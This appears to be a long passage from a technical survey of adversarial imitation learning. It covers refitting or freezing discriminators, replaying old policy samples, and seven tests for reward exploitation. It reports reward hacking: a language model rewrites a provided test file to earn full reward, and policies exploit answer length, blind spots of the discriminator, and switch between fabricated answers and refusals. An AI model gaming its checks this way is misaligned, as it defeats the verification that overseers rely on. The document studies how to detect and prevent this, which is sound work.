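| Starting policy | Frozen, no length | Refitted, no length |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After copying the demonstrations | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Once the researchers removed the feature that the policy exploited, the frozen reward did about as well as the refitted one, with differences well within the margin of error. The remaining features all lie between 0 and 1, and the topic proportions must add up to 1, so the policy had less room to push any feature beyond its values in the demonstrations. Length, by contrast, could reach about four times the demonstrations' average before the software cut the answer off.

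Removing a feature works only if the designer knows which one the policy will exploit. Length was easy to suspect and could be removed from the list of eight features. When a discriminator reads whole answers, as GAD's does, length is implicit in the text and the designer can't simply delete it. The main argument for refitting is that the designer doesn't have to predict which feature the policy will exploit.

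### What refitting can correct

On the optimistic view, refitting solves exploitation because every exploit soon appears among the discriminator's negative examples. An experiment by Damani and colleagues shows this happening. Their language model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a program and returning it with an unchanged test file. The reward came from running whatever test file the model returned, so the model could earn the full reward by rewriting the test. Trained on this reward alone, it soon did. When the researchers multiplied the reward by a refitted discriminator's output, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to a final rate of 1%, compared with more than 96% for models constrained only by a KL penalty.

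The temporary rise is part of how the correction works, because the discriminator could learn that rewritten tests were typical of the model only after the model had produced enough of them. In a simulator, a brief period of exploitation does little harm, but a physical robot may break something in that time. Rare exploits also go uncorrected for longer. If one answer in 10,000 contains an exploit and each discriminator batch holds 256 answers, only about one batch in 40 contains an example.

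The demonstrations must also be free of the exploit, because an ideal discriminator penalizes cheating only when the policy cheats more often than the demonstrator. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, 10% of the demonstrations included cheating, so the policy's 1% cheating rate is lower than imitation alone would guarantee.

Refitting cannot correct an exploit that the discriminator's inputs do not show. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a plate, using a refitted discriminator that received only eight joint positions. After 150 rounds, the share of episodes in which the object reached the plate had risen from 26.2% to 68.8%, but the object was still there at the end in only 46.5% of episodes. In one episode, the arm put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. This discriminator cannot detect where the object is, however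 often it is refitted. The missing input may not be the whole cause, since a student that learned from the teacher's action probabilities had a similar gap between reaching the plate and keeping the object there, and even the teacher sometimes lost the object again.

PARED has a similar but subtler limit, because its discriminator can detect only differences in the averages of its features, their squares and their pairwise products, which make 44 numbers. If the policy matches the expert on these, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5 everywhere, however much the answers differ otherwise. Refitting also did not always bring the policy's features closer to those of the demonstrations. In the run that started from the original model, a measure of the distance between the two sets of features fell from 0.0650 to 0.0199. In the run that started from the copying policy, it rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236,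 even though the AUC stayed near 0.5 and the judged quality improved.

A refitted discriminator can also repeatedly rely on the wrong feature. When Damani and colleagues gave one the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of the stories instead. Such swings depend partly on whether the discriminator forgets earlier policies.

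### When refitting alone collapsed

The strongest evidence against relying on refitting alone comes from video generation. *CoRe* (Su, Han et al., 2026) trained a video generator using a reward model's scores for its compressed, unfinished videos. With a frozen reward model, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. This happened even though the generator was also training on real videos to limit its drift. Without that training, the videos collapsed within 100 steps.

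The researchers then refitted the reward model on the generator's current videos, but this alone did not prevent the failure. The share of videos with clear motion first rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate. It later fell to between 17% and 19%, and the generator produced almost static videos. This happened by step 450 at the higher learning rate and by step 750 at the lower one.

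Part of the problem was that the generator was trained to reach a fixed score of 0.9, while the reward model scored both real and generated videos near 0.55, so training never stopped pushing the score up. Su and colleagues changed the target to the score of a real video for the same prompt and gave no additional reward for exceeding it. In runs from the same starting point, 69% of videos had clear motion with the new target, compared with 57% with the fixed one. Adding a term that pulled the features of generated videos towards those of real ones raised the share above 80%.

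Unlike in imitation learning, the reward model here also learned from pairs of better and worse real videos, and its gradient went directly into the generator, which makes the reward model's errors easier to find than by trial and error. The collapse shows that a reward model can keep up with the generator's samples and still push it in a bad direction, though a refitted GAIL discriminator won't necessarily fail in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a shared exploit if nothing external anchors them.

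On balance, the evidence supports refitting the discriminator by default during policy training, although refitting does not guarantee that exploitation will stop. It corrected the runaway length in both language-model experiments and most of the cheating in the puzzles. In each case, the exploit was common, visible to the discriminator, and rare or absent in the demonstrations. If any of these conditions fails, the designer needs to give the discriminator better input or check separately whether the policy is doing the task.

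*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) updates the discriminator only when the average of −ln(1 − D) over the last three policy updates exceeds 1, and freezes it otherwise. If all samples score alike, this threshold corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The rule keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy but lets it resume learning once the policy scores well.

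### Uses for a frozen reward

A frozen discriminator is safer for choosing among answers than for training a policy. In reranking, a model writes several answers and the one the discriminator scores highest is returned. Choosing the best of 16 makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one.

The benefit can be small, however. Wiliński and colleagues fitted PARED's discriminator to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, which it did well (AUC 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children). They then used it to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. The chosen answer beat a random one from the same set in 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults alone the figure was 54.1%, which is compatible with no benefit. The discriminator had learned to tell two models apart,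 which differs from ranking one model's answers, and those answers were often alike.

Freezing also makes a reward easier to inspect. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a separate discriminator to length and topics alone and found that its scores on held-out answers correlated with length at more than 0.9. A designer can run this check before training the policy and remove or cap the suspicious feature. The coefficients of a refitted discriminator are just as readable, but they describe how the expert differs from the latest policy and can change with each round.

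Reusing a saved discriminator to train a new policy is the most demanding purpose. AIRL is designed for this, but reusing an ordinary discriminator has all the risks of freezing. A designer who has to do so should prefer features with natural limits, keep a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and stop early, since the usable period in GAD's frozen run lasted only about 300 steps.

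## Which policy samples to train against, and how fast

Refitting the discriminator corrects an exploit only while the negative samples include examples of it. Once the policy drops the exploit, a discriminator trained only on fresh samples can stop recognizing it, and the policy can then return to it. Keeping old policy samples among the negatives counters this but makes the reward less accurate for the current policy. The designer has to choose the mix of old and new samples and how often to update the discriminator.

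### How a policy cycles between old tricks

Suppose a language model answers hard questions. The expert answers 98% of them correctly, makes up an answer to 1% and refuses 1%. The policy can solve only 9%, makes up an answer to 90% and refuses 1%, so the best discriminator's logit is −4.5 for a made-up answer and 0 for a refusal. Refusing is much easier to learn than solving the questions, so the policy switches to refusing 90% of the time. The two logits then swap, and making up answers becomes attractive again.

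| Policy's current habit | Negatives | Made-up answer | Refusal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | Fresh only | −4.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Refusing | Fresh only | 0 | −4.5 | 2.4 |
| Refusing | Half fresh, half stored | −3.1 | −4.2 | 2.4 |

In the last row, the stored half contains equal numbers of answers from the two periods. Switching back to made-up answers raises the logit by 1.1 instead of 4.5, so the policy can gain much only by answering correctly.

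Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, report this kind of cycling in a language model that learns to reason from expert answers. In their method, RARO, a single model acts as both policy and discriminator. The discriminator is given a question, an expert answer and a policy answer. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the discriminator receives 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie.

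The policy learned to rotate through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the discriminator. To prevent this, half of the discriminator's comparisons come from a replay buffer of all earlier policy answers, and half come from the current batch. On a set of math problems, removing the buffer lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 35.4%. This was the largest drop from removing any of the method's five main components, and it left the model no better than one trained only to copy expert answers (35.7%).

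Without the buffer, the discriminator's own reward swung severely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually declared ties by default. The tie reward explains this outcome. If the discriminator always picks an answer, its average reward equals its accuracy, so declaring a tie gives a higher reward whenever that accuracy is below 55%. Ties are therefore the discriminator's best choice if the policy keeps its accuracy near chance. Every policy answer then receives 0.6, so the reward becomes uninformative.

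Cai and colleagues infer cycling from swings in the reward, which is mostly indirect evidence. The evidence that the buffer helped is stronger, because accuracy on mathematics does not depend on the discriminator's scores.

A further test suggests that the policy was not exploiting the final discriminator much on mathematics. The researchers had the model write 16 answers to each problem and used the discriminator to pick one in a knock-out tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6%. If the policy had mainly been exploiting the discriminator, the selected answers would not have been correct so much more often.

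The same test gave weaker results for poetry, where the rewards kept swinging even with the buffer. GPT-5 compared the models' poems with human ones. With the tournament, the smallest model's win-rate rose only from 7.8% to 8.2%, the middle-sized model's rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, and the largest model's stayed at 25.0%. For at least two of the three models, then, the discriminator's preferences among the policy's own poems were only weakly related to quality as GPT-5 judged it. The swings may partly reflect the task, since many styles of poem can be equally good.

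### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues add old samples to generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. They call these samples persistent negatives. Each stored item contains a prompt, the teacher's answer and an earlier answer by the student. The discriminator's negatives then follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ρ) · P + ρ · H

where P is the current student's distribution, H is the distribution of the stored answers and ρ is the stored share. The best discriminator's score becomes ln(E / Q), plus a constant for each prompt, instead of ln(E / P). The student itself still learns only from fresh answers.

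In their example, the teacher gives answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. With fresh negatives only, A scores higher than B by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

Now suppose that the stored answers contain both types equally and that ρ is 0.5. The mixture is 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to

ln(0.8 / 0.35) − ln(0.2 / 0.65) ≈ 2.01

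The reward still favours A, but it reacts less strongly to one version of the student.

With only two types of answer, the smaller gap would not change the student's training. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 produce practically the same update. Old samples affect the student only if they change the order or relative spacing of the answers' rewards, as they did with the made-up answers and refusals above.

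Ma and colleagues tested the method on two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. Stored comparisons replaced half of each batch of 256, so both methods used the same number of discriminator examples and updates. Three language models judged the answers on four sets of prompts. In the table, a score of 50 means the judge rated the student's answers as highly as the reference answers.

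| Student | Judge | Copying only | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The average gains over GAD are small, from 1.0 to 2.0 points, but scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These combinations share prompts, so they are not independent tests. For the Qwen student, persistent negatives improved on GAD by more than GAD improved on copying, according to two of the judges.

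The researchers also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer. Over 748 updates, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with persistent negatives. During these dips, the discriminator scored the student's answer higher more than half the time, as happened permanently with the frozen discriminator in PARED. The dips were rare even without stored samples, and the comparison comes from one run of each method. Average accuracy was about 90% with both methods.

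These measurements do not rule out subtler exploitation. The reported results omit answer length, which drifted upwards in the original GAD experiments, and a judge, like the discriminator, may favour longer answers.

The store is also too small to protect against tricks the policy used much earlier in training. It holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 steps, but the instability in RARO appeared after about 300 steps. The gains therefore probably come more from a steadier reward than from keeping comparisons for a long time.

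### What old samples cost

Old samples bias the reward because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old and current samples instead of the current policy alone. Suppose the student in the two-type example has learned to give A 80% of the time, like the teacher, but the stored answers are still only 20% A. An equal mixture of stored and current answers is half A and half B, so A scores higher than B by ln 4, or 1.39, when the two should score the same. The reward keeps pushing the student past the teacher, as a frozen discriminator would.

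This push soon fades with a store of 16 steps but lasts longer with a store that keeps everything. If 70% of the stored answers are type A and ρ is 0.5, the two types score equally only when the student gives A 90% of the time, because the mixture is then 80% A.

Ma and colleagues prove that stored samples make the reward more accurate overall if they reduce its variance by more than the square of the bias they add. The proof assumes this reduction and does not show how large it is in practice. Keeping the store small and filling half of every batch with fresh samples both limit the bias, but no formula gives the best mix in advance.

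### Large buffers in control tasks

In robot control, researchers reuse old samples mainly to save practice time. In discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), Kostrikov and colleagues draw the discriminator's negative examples from a buffer of steps taken by all past policies. In principle, they could remove the resulting bias with importance weights, which multiply each sample's loss by the current policy's density divided by the buffer's. Each sample of a move that makes up 6% of the current policy's steps but 1% of the buffer would then count six times.

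These densities are hard to estimate, and a few samples with very large weights could dominate an update. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore left the weights out and found that the method still worked well. They also added a gradient penalty, because a discriminator trained on reused data overfits easily.

Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers they tried worked best as a source of negatives. One likely reason applies only to learners that reuse old data. DAC, for example, trains its policy on both old and new steps and computes their rewards with the latest discriminator, so the discriminator must remain accurate on old behaviour. GAD's discriminator does not need to, because the students learn only from fresh answers.

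The finding also provides little evidence about exploitation, because Orsini and colleagues ranked settings by true task return averaged over training, which favours fast learning. A discriminator trained on uniform samples from a huge buffer may be slow to correct a new exploit. Suppose the buffer holds a million steps and the policy then spends 10,000 steps on an exploit that makes up 1% of the expert data. The exploit also makes up about 1% of the buffer, so the discriminator's optimal logit for it is still about 0. If half of the negatives came from those latest 10,000 steps, the optimal logit would be about −3.9.

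Damani and colleagues draw half of each batch of negatives from the latest policy outputs and half from a reservoir, a random selection from the whole run in which early and late outputs have about the same chance of being kept. The reservoir lets the discriminator keep training on old samples without the need to store every one. Their comparisons do not isolate the reservoir's effect, so the case for it rests on the reasoning above and the RARO result.

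### Matching the discriminator's speed to the policy's

If the discriminator learns much faster than the policy, it separates expert samples from policy samples almost perfectly, and the reward becomes nearly flat. If it learns too slowly, it behaves like a frozen discriminator, and the policy has time to exploit it.

How fast the discriminator learns depends on more than its number of updates. A very low learning rate can make frequent updates harmless, as it did for the unregularized discriminators that Orsini and colleagues tested. Orsini and colleagues usually trained the discriminator and the policy on the same number of batches, and doubling the number of discriminator batches slightly improved results on the hand-manipulation tasks. In RARO, where both roles share one network, the weights on their losses set the balance. For mathematics, the discriminator's loss had eight times the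 weight of the policy's. For poetry, the validation score was highest, at 68.8, when the policy's loss had 67% of the total weight, compared with 64.0 at 80% and 66.2 at 33%.

A fixed ratio cannot adapt when one side starts to improve faster. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* adjusts the updates during training. Its policy plays chords to a live melody without knowing which notes come next. A coherence reward measures how well the chords fit the melody, and policies trained without a discriminator exploit it by repeating a few safe chords. The researchers add a discriminator reward, −ln(1 − D), for chord sequences that resemble those in real songs.

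Training lasts for 1,000 policy updates. During the first 200, the discriminator trains once after every five policy updates. After that, the threshold rule applies, and the discriminator trains only when the average reward it has recently given the policy exceeds 1. This resulted in 27 discriminator updates over the remaining 800 policy updates, compared with 40 over the first 200.

The table shows results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time steps at which the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

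| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Full method | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Discriminator reward doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Discriminator also receives the melody | 0.467 | 23.5 |
| Only the rule against invalid output | 0.488 | 25.1 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. In a study with 12 musicians, the full method also scored significantly higher on adaptation speed and the player's sense of control than an earlier system without a discriminator.

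When the researchers removed the full method's penalties for invalid output, long silences, early stopping and repeated chords, the policy still exploited the combined reward. It produced invalid sequences, such as ones that held a chord before starting it. Real songs never do this, so an ideal discriminator would have given these sequences almost no reward. The discriminator did not prevent the exploit, either because it scored the invalid sequences too highly or because the coherence reward outweighed its low scores. The experiment does not show which.

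Doubling the discriminator's reward made harmony worse than it was without a discriminator. The discriminator receives only the chords, so the policy can get a high reward for a natural progression that does not fit the melody. Adding the melody to the discriminator's input did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that the discriminator then memorized specific melody-chord pairs.

They did not compare the adaptive schedule with a fixed one, so its contribution is unknown. Its trigger also depends on the average reward, so it can miss exploitation by a minority of sequences. If 20% of the policy's sequences exploit a blind spot and score D = 0.99 while the rest score 0.05, the average reward is 0.96 and the discriminator stays frozen.

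### A discriminator beside a task verifier

The discriminator in the music system restrains a policy that would otherwise exploit another reward. A discriminator did the same in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where the other reward came from a verifier that automatically checked the answer. It almost entirely stopped the model from rewriting the test file. The way the researchers combined the two rewards was important to that result.

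The table compares their choice, multiplying the verifier's verdict (1 or 0) by D, with adding the two. The values of D are illustrative.

| Output | Verdict | D | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheating | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that cannot yet solve the puzzle gains 0.51 by cheating under the sum but only 0.01 under the product. In the experiments, the product did better on the puzzles, while the two performed similarly on bug fixing, where cheating was not the main problem.

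The reward used in the product must never be negative, or a correct answer could earn less than a wrong one. With the logit, a correct answer at D = 0.3 would earn −0.85, while a wrong answer would earn 0.

The product's protection also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains seven honest failures and one cheat with a reward of 0.01. The cheat's reward is only 0.009 above the group's average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would raise this difference to 2.6, the same value a genuine solution would get among seven failures. Damani and colleagues leave out this division. Designers who use the product but keep the division may lose much of the product's benefit.

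The discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the verifier, so it cannot reduce its loss by learning to spot wrong answers, which the verifier already rejects. After 20 warm-up steps, it also stops training whenever its accuracy on the latest policy batch is 80% or higher. This threshold has the same weakness as the music system's. If the discriminator misses a cheat that appears in 10% of the outputs but classifies everything else correctly, its accuracy is 90% and it does not train.

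Exploitation of the discriminator must be measured separately from cheating on the verifier, because a policy that rarely cheats on the verifier may still exploit the discriminator. On the puzzles, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy of a model trained on a test it could not alter, so any remaining exploitation did little harm to task performance.

For stories, the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one. Damani and colleagues had a different model, GPT-5.5, label 15 stylistic features, such as genre and pacing. When the policy was trained on the verifier alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the styles much closer to the human ones, while the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. The discriminator had not received the style labels, so this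 is fairly good evidence that it rewarded real similarity to human stories.

That evidence applies to the discriminator that read short descriptions of the stories. When the discriminator read the full text, story length swung during training, even though the general training recipe included the reservoir of old samples. Keeping old samples therefore does not seem to stop cycling when the discriminator's input offers a shortcut.

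### Monitoring for forgetting

An even mix of fresh and old negatives is a reasonable starting point, since RARO, persistent negatives and Damani and colleagues' method all use it. To check for forgetting, the designer can save examples of bad behaviour from earlier rounds, keep them out of the discriminator's training and score them regularly. If their scores rise again, the store of old negatives is too short or its share of the mix is too small. If a new kind of bad behaviour keeps a high score for many rounds, the designer should increase the share of fresh negatives or update the discriminator more often.

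An adaptive schedule should also respond to the few percent of policy samples that score highest, because a rare exploit may barely change the average score. Some of these samples will be good imitations, so the designer has to inspect them before deciding whether the discriminator needs more training.

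## Testing whether the policy exploits its reward

The curves available at the end of training all come from the discriminator whose reward the policy was trained to maximize. Finding out whether the policy imitates the expert or exploits that reward requires evidence from outside the training loop, which the seven checks below can provide.

### Why the training curves mislead

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup, and the discriminator receives only the arm's joint positions. The policy learns to copy the expert's movements with an empty gripper. The reward rises, the loss settles and the discriminator's output ends near 0.5, as they would if the policy carried the cup.

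The discriminator reward is also a poor guide for choosing between runs, because each run has its own discriminator, which changes in every round. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, using three imitation methods, one of them adversarial. They then simulated designers who each chose from 25 configurations without access to the true reward. For the adversarial method, choosing the run with the highest discriminator reward usually gave a worse policy than choosing the run whose actions best matched the expert's on the recorded states.

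*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) proposes dividing the policy's reward by the reward that the same discriminator gives the expert. Errors that affect both rewards should then cancel. If the policy finds behavior that the discriminator wrongly rewards, only the policy's reward rises, so the division does not remove the error. When rewards are positive, though, a ratio well above 1 is a warning that the policy may be exploiting such an error.

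### 1. Score held-out demonstrations

The designer keeps about five demonstrations out of training and compares the final discriminator's average logit on them with its average logits on the training demonstrations and on new policy episodes. If the held-out demonstrations score about the same as the policy episodes, the discriminator has memorized its training data, as it did with the distractor blocks in the lifting task. If both sets of demonstrations score equally, as they would in the cup example, the test rules out memorization but no other problem.

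Hussenot and colleagues found that closeness to held-out demonstrations was no better for choosing settings than closeness to the training ones, and they suggest using all demonstrations for training. They point out that adversarial training did not directly optimize their measures, so a validation set mattered less. But training does directly optimize the discriminator's score on the training demonstrations, so their advice does not carry over to this check.

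### 2. Compare episode lengths and simple statistics

The next step is to compare the policy's episode lengths, speeds, forces and contacts with the expert's. The designer should compare whole distributions, since a policy that alternates between standing still and lurching can have the right average speed. The designer should also count how many of the expert's behaviors the policy reproduces, because a policy that has collapsed onto one of an expert's five ways of walking looks normal in every episode.

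A more systematic version is the state divergence, which did best of the measures Hussenot and colleagues tried. They scaled each state variable to a standard deviation of 1 and computed the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the policy's states would have to move to match the expert's distribution. Choosing the method and its settings by this distance gave returns similar to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. On the hand-manipulation tasks, however, each method did much better when the researchers chose its settings by true return. Published results tuned on the true return therefore overstate the performance a designer can expect without access to that return.

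Copying settings from another task is less reliable. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrations score 1, adversarial imitation with settings chosen on Hopper scored 1.19 on Hopper, 0.06 on the humanoid and 0.08 on door opening.

The state divergence ignores actions and the order of events, and it needs a meaningful measure of distance between states, which raw images don't provide. It can also miss small errors that make the task fail, such as a gripper closing 1 cm too high.

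The designer should test the checkpoint that will be used, because two runs with the same settings can differ. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) reports that the results of two adversarial methods varied widely when the researchers selected policies without the true reward. A measure used to select the checkpoint is also no longer independent evidence of its quality. If the designer picks the best of 500 scores, from 25 configurations with 20 checkpoints each, part of the winner's lead will be luck.

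*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) extends this line of work to robots on which every trial is expensive. Its score requires no new episodes because it compares the policy's predicted actions with those in held-out successful recordings. It tolerates errors no larger than the usual differences between recorded actions in similar states. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the scores of all earlier steps, so a serious error also lowers the value of every later step. In a recording of 100 steps, a single step score of 0.5 lowers the total from 1 to 0.545 at step 10, but only to 0.95 at step 91.

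On eight simulated manipulation tasks, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the checkpoints' success rates, compared with −0.22 for mean squared action error. The score still ranked the best of 12 checkpoints first only 44% of the time. The experiments did not include policies trained against a discriminator. The score also uses only recorded states, so it can show where a policy would leave the expert's path but not what the policy does afterwards.

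### 3. Replace the reward with a constant

The designer trains a second policy with the same settings but a constant reward of the same sign, such as 0.69 in place of −ln(1 − D) or −0.69 in place of ln D. A logit reward can take either sign, so it needs both a positive and a negative control. The difference between the two policies' results is the discriminator's contribution. This can be smaller than the first policy's results suggest, since a constant reward alone produced decent hopping in Hopper. With fixed-length episodes, a constant reward contains no information, so the control policy should fail. If it succeeds, either the task is too easy to test the discriminator or the policy is getting information about the expert some other way.

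This control requires a full training run. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a quicker test of the software itself, using tiny tasks that each isolate one weakness. In two of them, the agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps or move to a third state that ends the episode. The true reward is +1 per step in the first task, so the agent should continue, and −1 per step in the second, so it should stop.

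The researchers ran three implementations of GAIL, nominally the same algorithm, 15 times each. The versions from the imitation and Stable Baselines packages matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. The third implementation did the reverse. A sound implementation should pass both tasks, but any of these three could look excellent on a benchmark that suits its bias.

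Another task tests how the reward extends to new situations. The expert always takes action 1, but the learner starts in a different state, where action 1 leads to a true reward of −1 and action 0 to +1. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random because they rewarded action 1 itself. The demonstrations could not have shown the right choice, so this failure shows what the reward will favour outside the data, not a programming error. The tasks belong to seals, an open-source collection that also includes fixed-length versions of common control tasks. Passing them does not show whether a particular finished run has blind spots.

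### 4. Train a fresh discriminator

For this check, the designer records new episodes of the final policy and trains a new classifier to distinguish them from demonstrations. The classifier should have a different architecture and, above all, inputs that the original discriminator lacked, such as contact forces, object positions or whole episodes instead of single steps. The designer should compute the AUC, the chance that a random expert sample scores above a random policy sample, on whole episodes held out from training. If only individual steps were held out, the classifier could succeed by memory, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The designer should also record the policy in the form that will be deployed. Orsini and colleagues found that switching off the policy's exploration noise improves its performance, so the two forms can behave differently.

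An AUC near 0.5 means that the new classifier found no difference. How near depends on the number of test episodes. If each episode gets one score and there is no real difference, the standard error is

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

for n expert and m policy episodes. With 20 of each it is 0.09, so an AUC of up to about 0.68 could be chance. With 100 of each, the limit is about 0.58.

A high AUC does not prove exploitation. In the experiment by Diwan and colleagues, a retrained discriminator separated the policy's movements from the recorded clips perfectly, even though policies trained with the same method learned to walk. To interpret a high AUC, the designer can train the same classifier to separate one demonstrator's recordings from another's, which shows how much separation is normal among acceptable behaviour. The designer can also remove groups of inputs until the AUC falls, which shows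 whether the classifier relies on a difference that may be harmless, such as motor vibration, or one that matters to the task, such as the cup's position.

A low AUC is weak evidence against exploitation if the fresh discriminator has the same inputs as the original. In the cup example, a classifier that receives only joint positions cannot detect that the gripper is empty.

### 5. Look for an AUC below 0.5

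This check reuses the original discriminator on held-out demonstrations and new policy episodes. An AUC clearly below 0.5 suggests exploitation, as with PARED's frozen discriminator, which had an AUC of 0.076. This is one of the few warning signs that require no new measurements or training.

The AUC can miss a rare exploit because it averages over all samples. Suppose 10% of the policy's samples exploit a blind spot and score above every expert sample, while an expert sample beats one of the remaining 90% with a probability of 0.6. The AUC is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from perfect imitation. The designer should therefore also find the score that only 1% of expert samples exceed and measure what fraction of policy samples exceed it. In this example, at least 10% do.

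### 6. Measure an outcome that training never used

The most direct check is whether the policy does the task, for instance whether the cup arrives on the shelf. The measure must play no part in the reward or in the choice of settings. Wiliński and colleagues used one language model, Gemma 3 27B, to score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness during training, and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the final policies. When they took a policy that had copied the demonstrations and trained it directly on Gemma's scores, its win rate as judged by Gemini fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. Reusing Gemma's scores for the evaluation could easily have hidden the decline.

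The number of trials limits what this check can show. If a policy succeeds in all of 20 episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure. The check can also mislead if it measures a badly chosen outcome. For example, if a camera is used only to detect whether a cup is on the shelf, a trial would count as a success even if the robot spilled the cup's contents.

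### 7. Train a new policy on the frozen reward

The last check takes the most computation. The designer freezes the final discriminator and trains a new policy on its reward from a random start. If the new policy earns a high reward and behaves well, this one attempt has found no exploit. If it earns a high reward and behaves badly, it has found an exploit, and the designer should search the original policy's episodes for the same behaviour. If it earns a low reward, the training has failed to optimize the reward and the result is inconclusive.

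The new policy can behave badly even if the original one does not, because the new policy passes through states that the original stopped visiting long ago. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found that rewards from GAIL-like methods consistently failed to train optimal policies from scratch, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. They attribute this to GAIL taking only a small policy step before the reward changes, whereas classical methods optimize the policy fully against each version of the reward. As a result, nothing guarantees that fully optimizing GAIL's final reward recovers the expert's behaviour. Combining several reward networks, occasionally resetting the policy and using a more stable loss made retraining more successful. The mirrored-maze experiments with VAIRL are a harder version of the same test.

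The original policy's quality can even be a misleading sign of the reward's quality. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. On the simulated HalfCheetah, they trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward was being learned. Longer training produced better original policies but worse new policies when these were trained on the learned reward. They suspect that the longer-trained policies supplied mostly good behaviour as training data, so the reward guided untrained policies poorly. A discriminator whose negatives come only from a late policy could have the same weakness.

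A designer who retrains a policy to look for exploits should also train it for longer than the original policy, because exploits may appear only late in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards for simulated traffic control, blood-glucose control and pandemic response. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies at first, but the glucose policy got worse when it trained for much longer than the reward had.

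### Comparing reward functions directly

Researchers who know the true reward, as in a benchmark, can compare it with a learned one without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose, called EPIC. It has to ignore differences that cannot affect which policy is best. One such difference is shaping, an added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) like the h terms in AIRL, where Φ is any function of the state. EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

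R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The researchers tested the distance in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. For each learned reward, the table shows its distance from the true reward on three samples of transitions, the true return of the policy trained alongside it, and the true return of new policies trained on it afterwards.

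| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original policy | Return, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 |
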